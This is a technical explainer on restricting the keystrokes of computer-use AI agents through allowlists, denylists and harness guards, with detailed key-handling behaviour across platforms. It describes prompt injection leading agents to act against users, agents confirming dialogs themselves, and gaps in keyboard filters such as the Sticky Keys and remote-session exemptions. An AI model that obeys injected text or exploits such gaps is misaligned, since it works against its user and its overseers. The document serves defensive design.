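# Allowlists and Denylists for Keystrokes in Computer-Use Agents

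## How an agent's keypress reaches an application

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through the same graphical interface that people use. It receives screenshots or a structured description of the screen and responds with mouse and keyboard input. Google, whose Gemini models can work this way, lists repetitive data entry, web application testing and product research among the uses. An agent can do much of what its user can do with a keyboard, including sending, deleting and buying, so developers look for ways to restrict the keys it may press. With an allowlist, the system accepts only the listed inputs; a denylist blocks the listed inputs and lets the rest through. A keystroke guard applies such a list to each key event and allows the event, refuses it or asks the user.

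One reason to guard keystrokes is that models make mistakes. Google advises developers not to use its computer-use feature for "actions where serious errors cannot be corrected". According to Anthropic's reference page *Computer use tool*, Claude sometimes assumes that an action has worked without checking the result. If a search box fails to open and the model doesn't check, it will type its query into whatever has keyboard focus.

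The other reason is prompt injection, in which someone places text in content such as a web page, email or image to make an agent that reads it act against its user's wishes. Anthropic trains Claude to resist such text and runs classifiers over the screenshots, but warns that Claude will in some circumstances follow commands it finds in content, even against the user's instructions. Google offers a similar scan of screenshots, which is off by default. Unlike these scans, which check the model's input, a keystroke guard checks its output, so it can stop a harmful keypress whether an error or an injection caused it.

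### The action loop

The model can act on the computer only through the harness, the program that receives the model's proposed action and carries it out. An earlier edition of OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* compares the harness to "the hands on the keyboard and mouse".

Google divides the loop into four steps. The harness sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model returns a function call, a short piece of structured text that names an action, such as a click or a keystroke, and gives a reason for it in an `intent` field. The harness executes the action, then takes a new screenshot and sends it back. The loop repeats from the model's response until the task ends.

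A proposed keypress does not change the screen by itself. OpenAI explains in its current guide that the status `completed` means the model has finished generating a call, and that the developer's application still has to execute it. A guard in the harness acts after the call is generated and before it is executed.

A model can return several actions at once, and it does not see the screen between them. Claude may return a click, some typing and a screenshot request in one response, and OpenAI's `computer` tool also returns an ordered list of actions. Because one batch can complete a multistep operation, Anthropic tells developers who require human confirmation of consequential actions to make that check before each action in the batch. It also tells them to stop a batch at its first failure, so if a harness reports a refused keypress as a failure, the rest of the batch will not run.

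### The keyboard actions on offer

Current interfaces divide keyboard input into text and keys. The table compares the Gemini 3.x actions for browsers and desktops with their counterparts for Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. A chord is one key pressed alone or with modifier keys such as Ctrl, Alt, Shift or Cmd.

| Input | Gemini 3.x | Claude toolset | GPT `computer` tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | `type`, with optional `press_enter` | `type` | `type` |
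| Single key | `press_key` | `key`, with optional `repeat` up to 100 | `keypress` |
| Chord with modifiers | `hotkey`, with a list of keys | `key`, with names joined by "+" | `keypress`, with several keys |
| Held key | `key_down`, later `key_up` | `hold_key`, up to 300 seconds | no separate action |
| Modifier held during a mouse action | no field on the click; `key_down` and `key_up` around it | `text` field on clicks, drags and scrolls | `keys` field on the mouse action |

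On phones Gemini has only `type` and `press_key`.

Gemini's `type` action can also press Enter, a non-printable key (one that produces no visible character), so typing text and pressing keys are less separate than the action names suggest. When Google's sample harness, which runs on the browser-control library Playwright, receives a `type` action, it presses Meta+A to select everything, presses Backspace to clear the field, types the text, and presses Enter if the model asked for that. A proposal to type "penguin" therefore becomes up to ten presses, seven for the letters and up to three others. If the cursor were in a long document instead of a search box, the first two presses would select and delete the document's text on a Mac.

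The same sample has no code for `press_key` or `hotkey`. For either action, it prints a warning and presses no key. The agent can still send Enter through `type`, so this doesn't block all non-printable keys.

OpenAI's newest arrangement, which it recommends for GPT-6 Astra, has the model write a script instead of choosing from a fixed set of actions. The harness runs the script in an isolated environment. The script can call Playwright or PyAutoGUI, a Python library that simulates the mouse and keyboard. It may also contain loops and conditions, so the keys it presses may depend on what happens while it runs.

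### One keypress, step by step

To press Enter, the model outputs the name of an action and the name of a key. The harness then translates the key name into the form that the next piece of software expects. For example, OpenAI's published helper for Playwright maps ENTER and RETURN to one name, DEL and DELETE to another, and CMD, COMMAND and META to a third, and it passes unfamiliar names along unchanged. A guard that checks names before this translation needs every spelling on its list, while one that runs afterwards needs only the translated form, plus a rule for names that the helper did not recognise.

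The harness then injects the keypress by producing an event that the receiving software treats as keyboard input. With browser automation, the harness calls a function such as Playwright's `page.keyboard.press` on a page it already controls. The event goes to that page, so the harness chooses a page instead of a window.

Operating-system input calls reach further. In OpenAI's recipe for a Linux desktop, the harness passes key names joined by "+" to `xdotool`, a command-line program that generates input events. These events can reach any program on the desktop. On macOS, the user must first grant the agent's software the Accessibility permission. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, the guide to computer use in the Claude Code programming tool, this permission lets Claude click, type and scroll. It covers all three together and does not distinguish one key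 from another.

The harness can also run outside the computer it controls. *HIDAgent* (Bigham, 2026) describes a device, built for under $30, that emulates a physical USB keyboard and mouse. A separate control computer runs the agent's code and receives the target's screen through an HDMI converter. It sends commands over a serial line to a small microcontroller, which passes them on as Human Interface Device input, the standard input from ordinary keyboards. The target needs no additional software, though iPhones required two accessibility settings and Macs ask for permission before accepting a new input device. Once the target has accepted the device, restrictions on automation software don't affect its input, and the natural place for a keystroke guard is the control computer.

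When the injected event arrives, the operating system normally delivers it to the active window, and the application passes it to the active control, here the search field. Code belonging to the field, the page or the application then responds, and the search begins. The operating system handles some chords itself, so they never reach the application. HIDAgent uses one of these chords to start a program without clicking. It presses Cmd or the Windows key with the space bar, types the program's name and presses Enter.

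### Focus in place of coordinates

A click action usually includes the coordinates of its target. Gemini's `click` takes x and y values from 0 to 999, which the harness scales to the size of the screen. The harness can look up what is at that point before clicking. `press_key` and `hotkey` take no coordinates, so the computer sends their keypresses to whichever window and control have focus when the keypresses arrive.

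In a sample program from OpenAI, the model has to click on a line of text to open the details of a fictional parcel. The harness finds the rectangle that the line occupies and accepts a left click only if its coordinates fall inside and no modifier key is down. It repeats the test immediately before clicking, in case the page has changed since the first approval. The harness refuses all `keypress` and `type` actions, which it could not test this way because they have no coordinates.

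Some clicks omit coordinates too. If the model gives none, Claude's `left_click` clicks at the current cursor position, which the harness can still read and check. The older Gemini 2.5 action for text entry, `type_text_at`, took screen coordinates and pressed Enter by default. The Gemini 3.x `type` action takes no coordinates and doesn't press Enter by default. The model clicks on a field first and then types, and the text goes into whatever that click focused, as Anthropic says of the same sequence in a Claude batch.

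Focus can move between the model's last screenshot and its keypress. If a dialog box opens in that time and takes the focus, an Enter meant for a search field goes to the dialog instead. Google recommends a consistent screen and a clean starting state partly because unexpected pop-ups can confuse the model. A harness can make misdirected keypresses less likely by setting the focus itself. In a demonstration on an isolated Linux desktop, OpenAI's driver (the part of the harness that performs the actions) focuses a text editor before every action and accepts only the text of one fixed note and the commands Select All and Save. This works because the task involves one window and the developer knew in advance what the agent would type.

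### Four places for a guard

A guard can act on the model's proposed action, on the injected event, inside the application, or on the resulting effect, and it has different information available at each point.

A guard that checks an action when the model proposes it has the action's name, its arguments and sometimes the model's stated reason. Google's service can attach a `safety_decision` that either requires the user's confirmation or blocks the action, and the harness has to act on it. Developers can also withhold whole actions from Gemini or Claude, but Anthropic tells them to return an error if Claude calls one anyway, so the harness should enforce the restriction and not rely on the model's list of tools. A guard at this point checks a `type` action before the harness expands it into separate keypresses. If the model proposes code to run, the guard has to check an entire script. OpenAI's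 sample code prints the script for the user and runs it only if they type "yes".

A guard can examine each key at the injected event, because the expansion is over by then. Claude Code has a check of this kind for one key. Pressing Esc anywhere stops the agent, and Anthropic says the software consumes the keypress so that prompt injection cannot use it to dismiss dialogs. A guard at this stage works equally well for keys from a structured action and keys from a script. It can identify each key, but the key alone is not enough to determine what the receiving program will do with it.

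An application's code connects each key to a command, so the application can ask for confirmation before deleting a file, or disable a command. But agent developers rarely control the applications their agents use, and an agent may be able to answer the confirmation itself. The earlier edition of OpenAI's guidance lets an agent accept a third party's "are you sure?" warning if the user's initial prompt explicitly allowed it.

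An effect-level control checks the resulting operation, such as a network request or a file deletion, regardless of the input that caused it. In OpenAI's parcel example, the harness aborts all the page's network requests, so a stray Enter could not submit anything to a server. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the page on desktop control in its Codex programming app, describes separate sandbox and approval settings for file edits and shell commands. It is difficult to make such controls cover everything an agent can do. The Codex feature cannot automate terminal applications, because commands entered there could bypass those settings. Changes made through other desktop programs may not appear in Codex's review pane until they are saved to disk. An effect-level control must also allow the operations the task requires. If the user has asked the agent to send an email, a rule that permits requests to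 the mail server will also permit a second, unwanted email unless it checks the recipient and the content.

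## How a list of permitted or forbidden keys decides

A keystroke guard looks up each key event in a table of rules. In the version below, a rule can allow a chord, block it or refer it to the user. The harness sends all of an action's key events or none of them.

```
held = {}                              # modifiers that are down now

check(action):
    trial  = copy of held
    result = allow
    for event in expand(action):       # every key event the harness will send
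        key = normalise(event.key)
        if event is a release:
            remove key from trial
            continue
        chord   = key if key is a modifier, else trial + key
        verdict = rules[chord] if chord is listed, else default
        result  = the stricter of result and verdict
        if key is a modifier: add key to trial
    return result                      # once the events are sent: held = trial
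```

Suppose a Gemini agent proposes `hotkey` with the keys `ctrl` and `w`, which closes a tab in most browsers. `expand` turns the proposal into four events: press ctrl, press w, release w, release ctrl. `normalise` converts the key names to the guard's spelling, Ctrl and W. The guard looks up Ctrl by itself, records that it is held down, and then looks up Ctrl+W. If the table has a rule for Ctrl+W, the guard applies that rule; otherwise, it applies the default. The guard looks up modifiers separately because some have an effect when pressed alone. On Windows, for example, the Windows key opens the Start menu.

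The guard checks the whole action before the harness sends any of it, because a partly completed action can do harm. If the harness clears a field and the guard then rejects the new text, the field is left empty. The guard can't check the whole action first when the model writes a script, as in OpenAI's newest setup, because the script's keys are not fixed in advance. It has to check each event as it occurs, and a refusal stops the script partway.

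### The default for unlisted keys

Each rule has its own verdict, so the kind of list depends only on the default, which applies when no rule matches. The table is an allowlist if the default is `refuse` and a denylist if it is `allow`. An author who knew every chord that could arrive could write the same policy either way, so the two lists differ only on inputs the author overlooked.

Under the long-standing security principle of fail-safe defaults, a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. This makes mistakes easier to catch. If an author leaves a necessary key off an allowlist, the agent gets stuck and someone notices. If an author leaves a dangerous key off a denylist, the agent works normally, perhaps for months, until an error or a prompt injection makes it press that key. A bug in the guard, such as a misspelt name that prevents a match, likewise makes an allowlist refuse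 a harmless key but makes a denylist let a forbidden one through.

MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, notes in its entry on incomplete denylists that developers often test for the best-known bad inputs and that attackers may find others. CIRCL's *Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, links 372 vulnerabilities to this entry. One, from August 2026, is in a coding agent that relied on an incomplete denylist to stop destructive shell commands.

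An allowlist typically errs by blocking a key the agent needs. This error is easier to find than a denylist's, but it can still stop the agent from completing a task. For example, an agent that cannot press an arrow key may be unable to choose a date in a calendar. After a few such failures, the developer will be tempted to permit whole groups of keys at once, including some that are dangerous in certain applications. An allowlist also doesn't protect against a permitted chord that reaches the wrong window or gets a new meaning in the application's next version. For websites, Google calls a blocklist a good starting point and an allowlist more secure. An allowlist is also more secure for keys, as long as it stays short.

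### Counting the chords

A keyboard with 100 ordinary keys might have four modifiers (Ctrl, Alt, Shift, and the Windows or Cmd key). Each modifier is either up or down, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and each ordinary key can be pressed with any of them, for a total of 100 × 16 = 1,600 chords. Some applications bind commands to two chords in succession, and there are 1,600 × 1,600 = 2,560,000 such sequences.

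Both figures can easily be higher. Windows has separate names for the left and right versions of each modifier, and eight modifier keys would give 256 combinations and 25,600 chords. Software can also send keys that no physical keyboard has. W3C's *UI Events KeyboardEvent key Values*, the web standard for key names, allows almost any Unicode character as a key value. Most of these chords do nothing in most programs, but a denylist's author has to know every chord that does something, and those differ from program to program.

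A list can cover all 1,600 chords without a separate rule for each. On a US keyboard, 48 keys produce characters, counting the space bar. With and without Shift, they make 96 chords, enough for plain English text. An allowlist with those 96 chords, plus Shift itself, blocks the other 1,504 without naming them. A denylist can get the same result by using patterns. One rule against every chord that contains Ctrl, Alt or Cmd covers 14 of the 16 modifier combinations, or 1,400 chords. The author then has to list the remaining 104, made up of Enter, Delete, Escape, the four arrows and 45 other keys, each with and without Shift. The two lists now give the same result for all 1,600 chords, but if someone plugs in a keyboard with a "play" key, the allowlist will block that key and the denylist will allow it.

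Sequences are harder to restrict because the algorithm above checks each chord separately, so it permits any sequence of permitted chords. The 96 text chords alone make 9,216 two-stroke sequences, and an application may bind some of them to commands. The guard would have to store the previous chord and identify the application receiving it to refuse one of these sequences while allowing ordinary typing.

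### Lists on locked-down Windows machines

Administrators of kiosks, tills and control rooms restricted keyboards long before computer-use agents existed. Microsoft's *Keyboard Filter* describes a Windows feature for devices with a dedicated purpose, available in the Enterprise, Education and IoT editions. The feature is a denylist that blocks the keys and key combinations an administrator selects and lets all others through. It takes effect only after the administrator turns it on and restarts the machine.

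An older version, for the Windows edition that ran on tills, also let keys through by default. According to Microsoft's *Predefined Key Filter Configuration (POSReady 7)* (2013), each predefined chord starts as "Not Configured", which generally means it works. Setting it to "Enabled" blocks it, because the label refers to the filter, not the key. An administrator who misread the label would get the opposite of the intended policy.

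Microsoft supplies 79 predefined entries for the current filter, 43 of which concern the Windows shell (the desktop, taskbar and Start screen). The rest include chords that close applications, lock the device or control media playback. Some entries cover variants, so blocking Alt+Tab also blocks Alt+Shift+Tab. Some of the descriptions are out of date. The list still describes Windows+I as opening the Settings "charm", part of a side menu from Windows 8, and Windows+C as starting the voice assistant Cortana. The same chord can run a different command in a new version of Windows, so someone has to review the list with each version.

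Siemens' *Disabled Windows Shortcut Keys* gives a much shorter list for the company's building-management software. Three chords never work in it: Alt+F4, Alt+Space and Windows+M. A "closed mode" disables 13 more, including Windows+R, Alt+Tab and Shift+Delete. These 16 chords are 1% of the 1,600 counted above.

Microsoft and Siemens both know Windows in detail, but each left out chords that the other thought worth blocking. Fourteen of Siemens's 16 entries also appear among Microsoft's 79, but Shift+Delete and Alt+Enter do not, so a Windows administrator would have to add them as custom rules. Microsoft lists Ctrl+Esc, which opens the Start screen, but Siemens does not, although closed mode may hide that screen by other means.

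Keyboard Filter cannot block the Sleep key, does not run in Safe Mode, and does not support remote desktop sessions. By default it exempts administrator accounts. If someone presses a "breakout" key five times in a row, Windows returns to the Welcome screen so that a technician can sign in. Microsoft warns that people can sometimes get around the filter when the accessibility feature Sticky Keys is on, and provides a setting that disables such features.

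The exemptions for remote sessions and administrators matter most for agents. The filter does not apply to an agent that works through a remote desktop session, or under an administrator account with the default setting. Microsoft says the feature covers physical, on-screen and touch keyboards, so before relying on it, developers should test whether it also catches the events that a harness injects.

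Siemens handles Ctrl+Alt+Delete differently. The chord still opens the security screen, but the software disables every button there except Cancel. This blocks the commands themselves, whatever input someone uses to reach them, while a list of keys blocks only certain inputs. According to Microsoft's *Predefined Key Filter Reference (POSReady 7)*, if an administrator blocks Alt+F4, the user may still close a window with the Close button or a menu. Ctrl+Esc and the Windows key both open the Start menu, so the administrator has to block both.

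### What normalisation must cover

A rule works as intended only if every equivalent form of an input is looked up under the same name. Microsoft, for example, accepts PageUp, PgUp and Prior for one key, and Delete and Del for another. The code in *Gemini Computer Use Integration*, a guide from the cloud browser company Browserless, passes unfamiliar names on unchanged, as OpenAI's helper does. If the browser library accepts a name that the guard doesn't recognize, a denylist will let that key through. Even a denylist should therefore refuse names it can't identify.

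Chord notation also needs care. Playwright's *Keyboard*, the library's keyboard reference page, writes Ctrl with the plus key as `Control++`, which a guard will misread if it splits names at every plus sign. Playwright also produces a capital A from `A`, `Shift+A` or `Shift+KeyA`. In the older Microsoft filter, a rule against a capital letter had to include Shift, according to Microsoft's *Custom Key Filter Configuration (POSReady 7)*.

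Keyboards also have duplicate keys. Browsers report both the Return key and the Enter key on the numeric keypad as "Enter", according to MDN's *Key values for keyboard events*, a reference for web developers. Keyboard Filter treats some pairs separately, so blocking the multiplication sign requires one rule for `*` on the main keyboard and another for `Multiply` on the keypad. Senso, a classroom-management program, needs two entries, `LWin+R` and `RWin+R`, to block the Windows Run box.

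A guard can usually treat the left and right versions of a modifier as the same key, so that one rule covers both. The exception is the right Alt key, which on many European layouts is AltGr and is used to type ordinary characters, such as @ on a German keyboard. If the guard treats AltGr as Alt, a rule against all Alt chords would prevent an agent from typing an email address.

#### Layouts and platforms

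A physical keyboard sends a scan code, a number that identifies the key but not the character on it. Windows converts this number into a virtual key according to the current layout. In Microsoft's example, the key to the right of P produces { on a US layout and Å on a Swedish one. Keyboard Filter can block by either code. A rule for a virtual key still works when a change of layout moves that key, but keys without a virtual key, such as the rotation lock on some devices, need a rule for the scan code. A device like HIDAgent, which emulates a USB keyboard, sends key codes, and the target's layout determines the characters. A guard on the control computer therefore needs that layout to work out which characters the keys will produce.

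The same command can have different shortcuts on different platforms. Select All is Ctrl+A on Windows and Linux but Cmd+A on a Mac, and Playwright calls the Cmd key Meta. The guard must use the shortcuts of the system that receives the keys, which may not be the system the guard runs on. For example, Browserless runs its browsers on Linux, while a customer's script may run on a Mac. Playwright's `ControlOrMeta` is meant to pick the right modifier, but Browserless warns that it chooses based on the script's machine, so a script on a Mac would send Meta to the Linux browser.

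#### Line breaks in typed text

An agent allowed only to type text can still press Enter if the text contains a line break, because a harness that types character by character may send the break as an Enter keypress. It may also send a tab character as a Tab keypress. `expand` should therefore count each line break as Enter and each tab character as Tab, and the table should have rules for both keys.

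Playwright can also enter text without pressing keys. Its `insert_text` function sends only an `input` event, which signals that a field's content has changed, so a line break inserted this way is not an Enter press. But a page with its own keyboard handling may not react to the text. Playwright's `type` function sends key events for characters on a US keyboard and only an `input` event for other characters. A guard that listened only for key events would therefore miss part of a text in French or Chinese.

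#### Modifiers held across actions

Gemini can propose `key_down` for Ctrl in one action and `press_key` for W several turns later, so neither action contains the full chord Ctrl+W. The guard can detect the chord only if it keeps `held`, its record of held keys, from one action to the next. It should clear that record only when the harness has released the keys.

The guard's record must also match the behaviour of the input library. In Playwright, a modifier that is pressed down affects later key presses until it is released, but the `type` function ignores it. If the agent holds Ctrl and then uses `type` to enter "w", the page receives the letter, whereas another library might send Ctrl+W. A guard built for the wrong behaviour would either refuse harmless text or let a forbidden chord through.

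The user's keyboard can add modifiers to the agent's keystrokes too. Microsoft designed Keyboard Filter to recognise Ctrl+Alt+Delete when Ctrl and Alt come from a physical keyboard and Delete from the on-screen one. A guard in the harness receives only the agent's events, so if the user is holding Ctrl when the agent presses W on the same desktop, the guard will check W rather than Ctrl+W.

### Gemini's typing action

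Google's sample harness shows how much `expand` can matter. It clears the field with Meta+A and Backspace before typing, but a check on the proposed action receives only one `type` with a text and perhaps a `press_enter` value. Nothing in the action indicates the deletion, because the Gemini 3.x action has no argument for clearing a field and the harness always clears it.

A guard that allows `type` by name will therefore allow this deletion even if Backspace is on its denylist. If the guard checks individual events instead, a rule against Backspace would block every typing action from this harness. The developer can remove the clearing step from the harness or permit those two presses only as part of typing into a known field.

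Other harnesses turn the same kinds of action into different keys. *Drive a browser with Gemini Computer Use*, a guide from Steel, another cloud-browser company, calls several of Gemini's actions "compound". Its program uses the keyboard even to open a web address.

| Proposed action | Google's sample | Steel | Browserless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type text | Meta+A, Backspace, text, Enter if requested | Ctrl+A, Backspace, text, optional Enter | text, Enter if requested |
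| Open an address | no keys | Ctrl+L, address, Enter | no keys |

A list that works with one of these programs may fail with another. A list that blocks Ctrl+L prevents agents on Steel's harness from opening a web address but doesn't affect agents on the other two. Google's Meta+A does not select all in a Linux browser, so the Backspace would usually delete only one character of the old text. The simplest precaution is for the guard and the harness to share a single `expand` function, so that the guard checks exactly the events the harness will send.

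The default for `press_enter` needs similar care, because Google changed it from true for the Gemini 2.5 action `type_text_at` to false for the 3.x action `type`. Google's sample code treats a missing value as false for both actions, which contradicts the documentation for the 2.5 action. If a guard also treated a missing value as false but the harness followed the documentation, the guard would find no Enter in a 2.5 action and the harness would then press it. The guard can prevent this by filling in missing values itself and passing the completed action to the harness.

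The change of version also affected lists of action names. Google lets developers exclude actions, and one of its examples for Gemini 2.5 excludes ten, including `key_combination`, the only action in that version dedicated to pressing keys. The purpose was to make room for custom functions, not to secure the keyboard, and `type_text_at`, which presses Enter by default, remained available. Gemini 3.x replaces `key_combination` with `press_key`, `key_down`, `key_up` and `hotkey`, none of which are on the old exclusion list.

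Developers could not stay with the older model, which shut down on July 28, 2026, according to Browserless, though Google's documentation still describes it as a legacy preview. A developer who carried the exclusion list over to a 3.x model would have given the agent four unrestricted keyboard actions. An allowlist of action names in the harness would have blocked all four until someone added them.

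## What Enter, Delete, Escape, Tab and Space do

Enter, Delete, Escape, Tab and Space are hard to put on an allowlist or a denylist because each has several effects, and the focused control usually determines which one occurs. The table gives common cases.

| Key | Focused control | Usual effect | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | Single-line field in a web form | Submits the form | Often not, once the server has acted |
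| Enter | Multi-line text field | Starts a new line | Yes |
| Enter | Message box in a chat program | Sends the message or starts a new line | A sent message only in part, as people may have read it |
| Enter | Desktop dialog | Presses the default button | Depends on the button |
| Enter | Terminal | Runs the command | Often not |
| Enter | Field with an unconfirmed Chinese or Japanese word | Confirms the word | Yes |
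| Delete, Backspace | Text field, nothing selected | Removes one character | Yes |
| Delete, Backspace | Text field, passage selected | Removes the passage | Usually |
| Delete | File or message in a list | Moves it to the trash | Usually, until someone empties the trash |
| Escape | Desktop dialog | Presses Cancel | The dialog can reopen, but its entries may be lost |
| Escape | Table cell during an edit | Discards the edit | Often not |
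| Escape | Full-screen video or page | Leaves full screen | Yes |
| Tab | Most controls | Moves focus to the next control | Yes, with Shift+Tab |
| Tab | Table cell during an edit | Accepts the edit | Usually |
| Space | Text field | Inserts a space | Yes |
| Space | Checkbox | Ticks or clears it | Usually, with a second press |
| Space | Button | Presses the button | Depends on the button |

### Enter in a web form

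On most websites, pressing Enter in a search or login field submits the form without a click on the submit button. This is implicit submission. WHATWG's *Form control infrastructure*, the chapter on forms in the HTML standard, specifies how a browser should respond:

1. The browser finds the form's default button, which is the first submit button in the page's code that belongs to the form.
2. If the default button is enabled, the browser fires a click event at it, and the click normally submits the form.
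3. If the default button is disabled, nothing happens. The browser does not move on to the next submit button.
4. If the form has no submit button at all, the browser counts its fields for text, search terms, phone numbers, web addresses, email addresses, passwords, dates, times and numbers. If there are two or more, nothing happens. Otherwise, the browser submits the form directly.

A search form with one field and no button therefore submits on Enter, even with three checkboxes added, because checkboxes don't count. A login form with an email field and a password field doesn't submit on Enter unless the developer adds a submit button.

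The click in step 2 is synthetic, since nobody used a mouse, but the page's code responds to it like any other click. hidde.blog's *Form events when submitting with keyboard* points out that scripts listening for clicks on the default button run before the form's `submit` event. If a shop attaches code to its "Buy" button, pressing Enter in the address field can run that code.

The default button may not be the one the user expects. If "Remove item" comes before "Save" in a form's code, pressing Enter in the quantity field will remove the item. Developers can cause this by accident, because a button inside a form usually submits the form unless they give it another type. An agent can't reliably identify the default button from a screenshot, because the page's styling can change the order in which the buttons appear.

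After the click, the browser normally checks the fields and stops if, for example, a required one is empty. Otherwise, it fires the `submit` event and then sends the data, unless a script on the page cancels the event. A complete form can pass the field checks even if the user didn't want to submit it. WHATWG says these checks are meant to help users and are not a security mechanism.

Browsers have also departed from the standard. Bynens (2011), in *Implicit form submission shouldn't work when the default button is disabled*, reported that WebKit, the engine behind Safari, submitted such forms anyway. The standard doesn't specify which key triggers implicit submission. According to MDN's *HTMLFormElement*, the key depends on the conventions of the operating system and device.

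### Enter in other programs

Desktop dialogs also have default buttons. According to Microsoft's *Dialog Box Programming Considerations*, pressing Enter in a standard Windows dialog sends the dialog's code a command with the identifier of the default button, or of OK. The program can change the default button while the dialog is open. If the focused control handles Enter itself, the default button is not pressed, as CodeGuru's *Processing Keyboard Messages* explains. An agent that presses Enter to get past a dialog accepts whatever the default is, which could be "Replace all files".

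In a multi-line text field, Enter normally starts a new line, but in chat programs it may send the message instead. Slack lets each user choose what Enter does, according to its *Set your Enter key preference*. Microsoft introduced the same choice in Teams in February and March 2026, with sending as the default, according to *Choose your "Enter" key behavior in Teams Chat Settings*. In Zulip, Enter starts a new line by default, according to Zulip's *Configure send message keys*. If Enter is set to send, an agent that types three paragraphs with line breaks may send three messages instead of one.

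The effect of Enter can change within one message box. The blog post *Avoiding Slack Accidentally Sending Messages Mid Code-Block* describes how Enter sends ordinary text and Shift+Enter starts a new line, but the two swap roles inside a block of code. To predict what Enter will do, a guard therefore needs the cursor's position as well as the program, the field and the user's preference.

In a terminal, Enter runs the command on the current line. Typing the command usually has no effect until then, so this one press can delete files or install software. If a program in the terminal is waiting for an answer to a prompt, Enter may instead accept the default. Claude Code's approval prompt labels terminals "equivalent to shell access", and Anthropic's desktop app lets Claude click in a terminal but not type.

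People also use Enter when writing Chinese and Japanese. Most type these languages through an input method, a program that converts phonetic spelling into characters. To write 日本 (Japan), someone can type "nihon", choose the characters from a list and press Enter to confirm them. This Enter does not send the message or start a new line. Browsers mark keypresses during this process with the `isComposing` property, which W3C's *Keyboard Events* defines. A chat program that ignores this property may send an unfinished sentence when the user presses Enter to confirm characters.

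If the user has left an input method on, an agent's first Enter can confirm a word and its second can send the message. A guard that receives only key names can't distinguish the two presses.

### Delete and Backspace

In a text field, Backspace removes the character before the cursor and Delete removes the one after it. If text is selected, either key removes all of it. With Claude's `repeat` option, a single action can remove a whole sentence even when nothing is selected.

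Outside text fields, Delete can remove whole objects. In Windows File Explorer, it moves the selected files to the Recycle Bin, and in many mail programs it moves the selected messages to the trash. One press acts on the whole selection, which may be one file or a thousand. Windows usually deletes files on a network drive permanently instead of moving them to the Recycle Bin. It asks for confirmation first, but an agent may be able to confirm by pressing Enter.

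#### Why Chrome stopped using Backspace to go back

Backspace in Chrome also used to take the user back to the previous page when no text field had focus. Someone who pressed it to correct a typo after focus had left the form could lose everything they had entered.

Chromium's *Remove the default backspace event handler*, the record of a code change in the open-source project behind Chrome, reports that users went back with Backspace on 0.04% of page views. About one in eight of those cases (0.005% of page views) came after the user had interacted with a form, and the developers wrote that users often lost data when this happened. They also cited years of complaints and noted that every platform had another key combination for going back. The figures covered only Windows and Mac because separate code handled the key on Linux, as Chromium's *Remove the backspace/shift+backspace navigating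 the page* explains.

Chrome was due to drop Backspace as a shortcut for going back in version 52, in July 2016, according to TechSpot's *Google experiments with removing backspace nav shortcut in Chrome*. Chromium's developers at first kept the old behaviour behind a switch in case too many users objected. More than a year later, aelias removed the switch in *Delete backspace-for-back RuntimeFeature* and referred users to an extension. Microsoft's Edge dropped the shortcut in 2018, according to *Avoiding Unexpected Navigation* (2020).

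Firefox took longer. In *Disable Backspace as a shortcut for navigating back in history*, a contributor with the user name Unfocused proposed collecting usage data to settle the question. The data later showed that 40 million people a month went back with Backspace and 2 million with Alt+Left. Chris Peterson, who wrote the change, argued that most of the 40 million were probably doing it by accident. His evidence was that 133 times as many people used Backspace to go back as used Shift+Backspace to go forward, while the ratio for the Alt+arrow shortcuts was below ten.

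Some users disputed this inference. One pointed out that he deliberately went back with Backspace but went forward with the toolbar button, so the ratio could not show that a press was accidental. Others noted that Firefox could often restore a form's contents when the user went forward again. These objections are reasonable, and Chromium's count of presses after form interactions is better evidence of harm than Mozilla's ratio. Mozilla still disabled the shortcut in Firefox 87 to prevent the loss of form data, but kept a setting that turns it back on.

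Google's sample harness presses Backspace before it types, so with the old shortcut it could have left the page if the model's click had missed the text field. In current versions of Chrome, pressing Backspace outside a text field normally does nothing, but an agent working in a user's own browser may still encounter the extension that restores the shortcut.

### Escape

Escape in a standard Windows dialog works much like Enter. According to Microsoft's *Exploring the signals the dialog manager uses for dismissing a dialog* (2026), Windows converts the keypress into a simulated click on the control with the identifier `IDCANCEL`, which is normally the Cancel button. If that control is disabled, Windows only beeps. The focused control can also handle Escape itself. Microsoft's *Intercepting messages before IsDialogMessage can process them* (2026) explains that after the conversion, the program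 can't determine what caused the click. To treat the key differently from the button, the program has to intercept the key before the conversion.

Cancelling is often the safest response to a dialog an agent didn't expect, but not always. The Cancel button in a progress window may stop an installation halfway. Escape may close a security warning before the user has read it.

Escape can also discard work. Under *keyboard support*, the keyboard rules for software from the marketing company Emarsys, Escape reverts changes made during inline editing, while Enter or Tab accepts them. If an agent has typed a long note into a table cell, Escape may remove all of it, and the program may have no saved version to restore.

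Escape exits full-screen mode in a browser, which lets the user get out if a page fills the screen with a fake login form. Exiting rarely does damage, though it could interrupt a presentation.

#### The user's stop key

Pressing Escape also stops Claude Code's computer use, and a macOS notification reminds the user of this the first time Claude uses the computer in each turn. Ctrl+C works too, but only in the terminal. After either keypress, Claude restores the windows it had hidden and returns control to the user.

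Claude Code consumes the Escape press, so the active application never receives it. Suppose a web page has manipulated Claude into opening a system dialog, and the user presses Escape to stop the agent. If the dialog also received the press, it could close before the user had read it. However, the user can't use Escape for anything else while the agent is working.

A developer who adopts the same stop key also has to handle cases where the model proposes Escape. If the harness can't distinguish the agent's keypress from the user's, an agent that presses Escape to close a menu will stop itself. Anthropic's guide doesn't explain how Claude Code handles this case. The simplest solution is to keep Escape off the agent's allowlist and let the agent click Cancel or Close instead.

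### Tab and Space

Tab normally moves focus to the next control, and Shift+Tab moves it back. Space activates a focused button. W3C's *Button Pattern*, a guide for web developers, gives Space and Enter the same effect, whether the button submits a form, cancels an action or deletes something.

An agent can use Tab and Space to press a button without clicking it. Suppose it has finished typing in a message box and the Send button is the next control. Tab moves the focus to Send, and Space then sends the message. Neither action includes coordinates or the button's name, and if the agent had pressed Space before Tab, it would only have added a space to the text.

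Pressing Enter or Space on a "state-changing element" also produces a click event in the browser. Hunt quoted the W3C rule that requires this in December 2025, and added that the behaviour differs when either key is held down. Developers who test a guard with single presses should therefore also test it with Claude's `hold_key` action.

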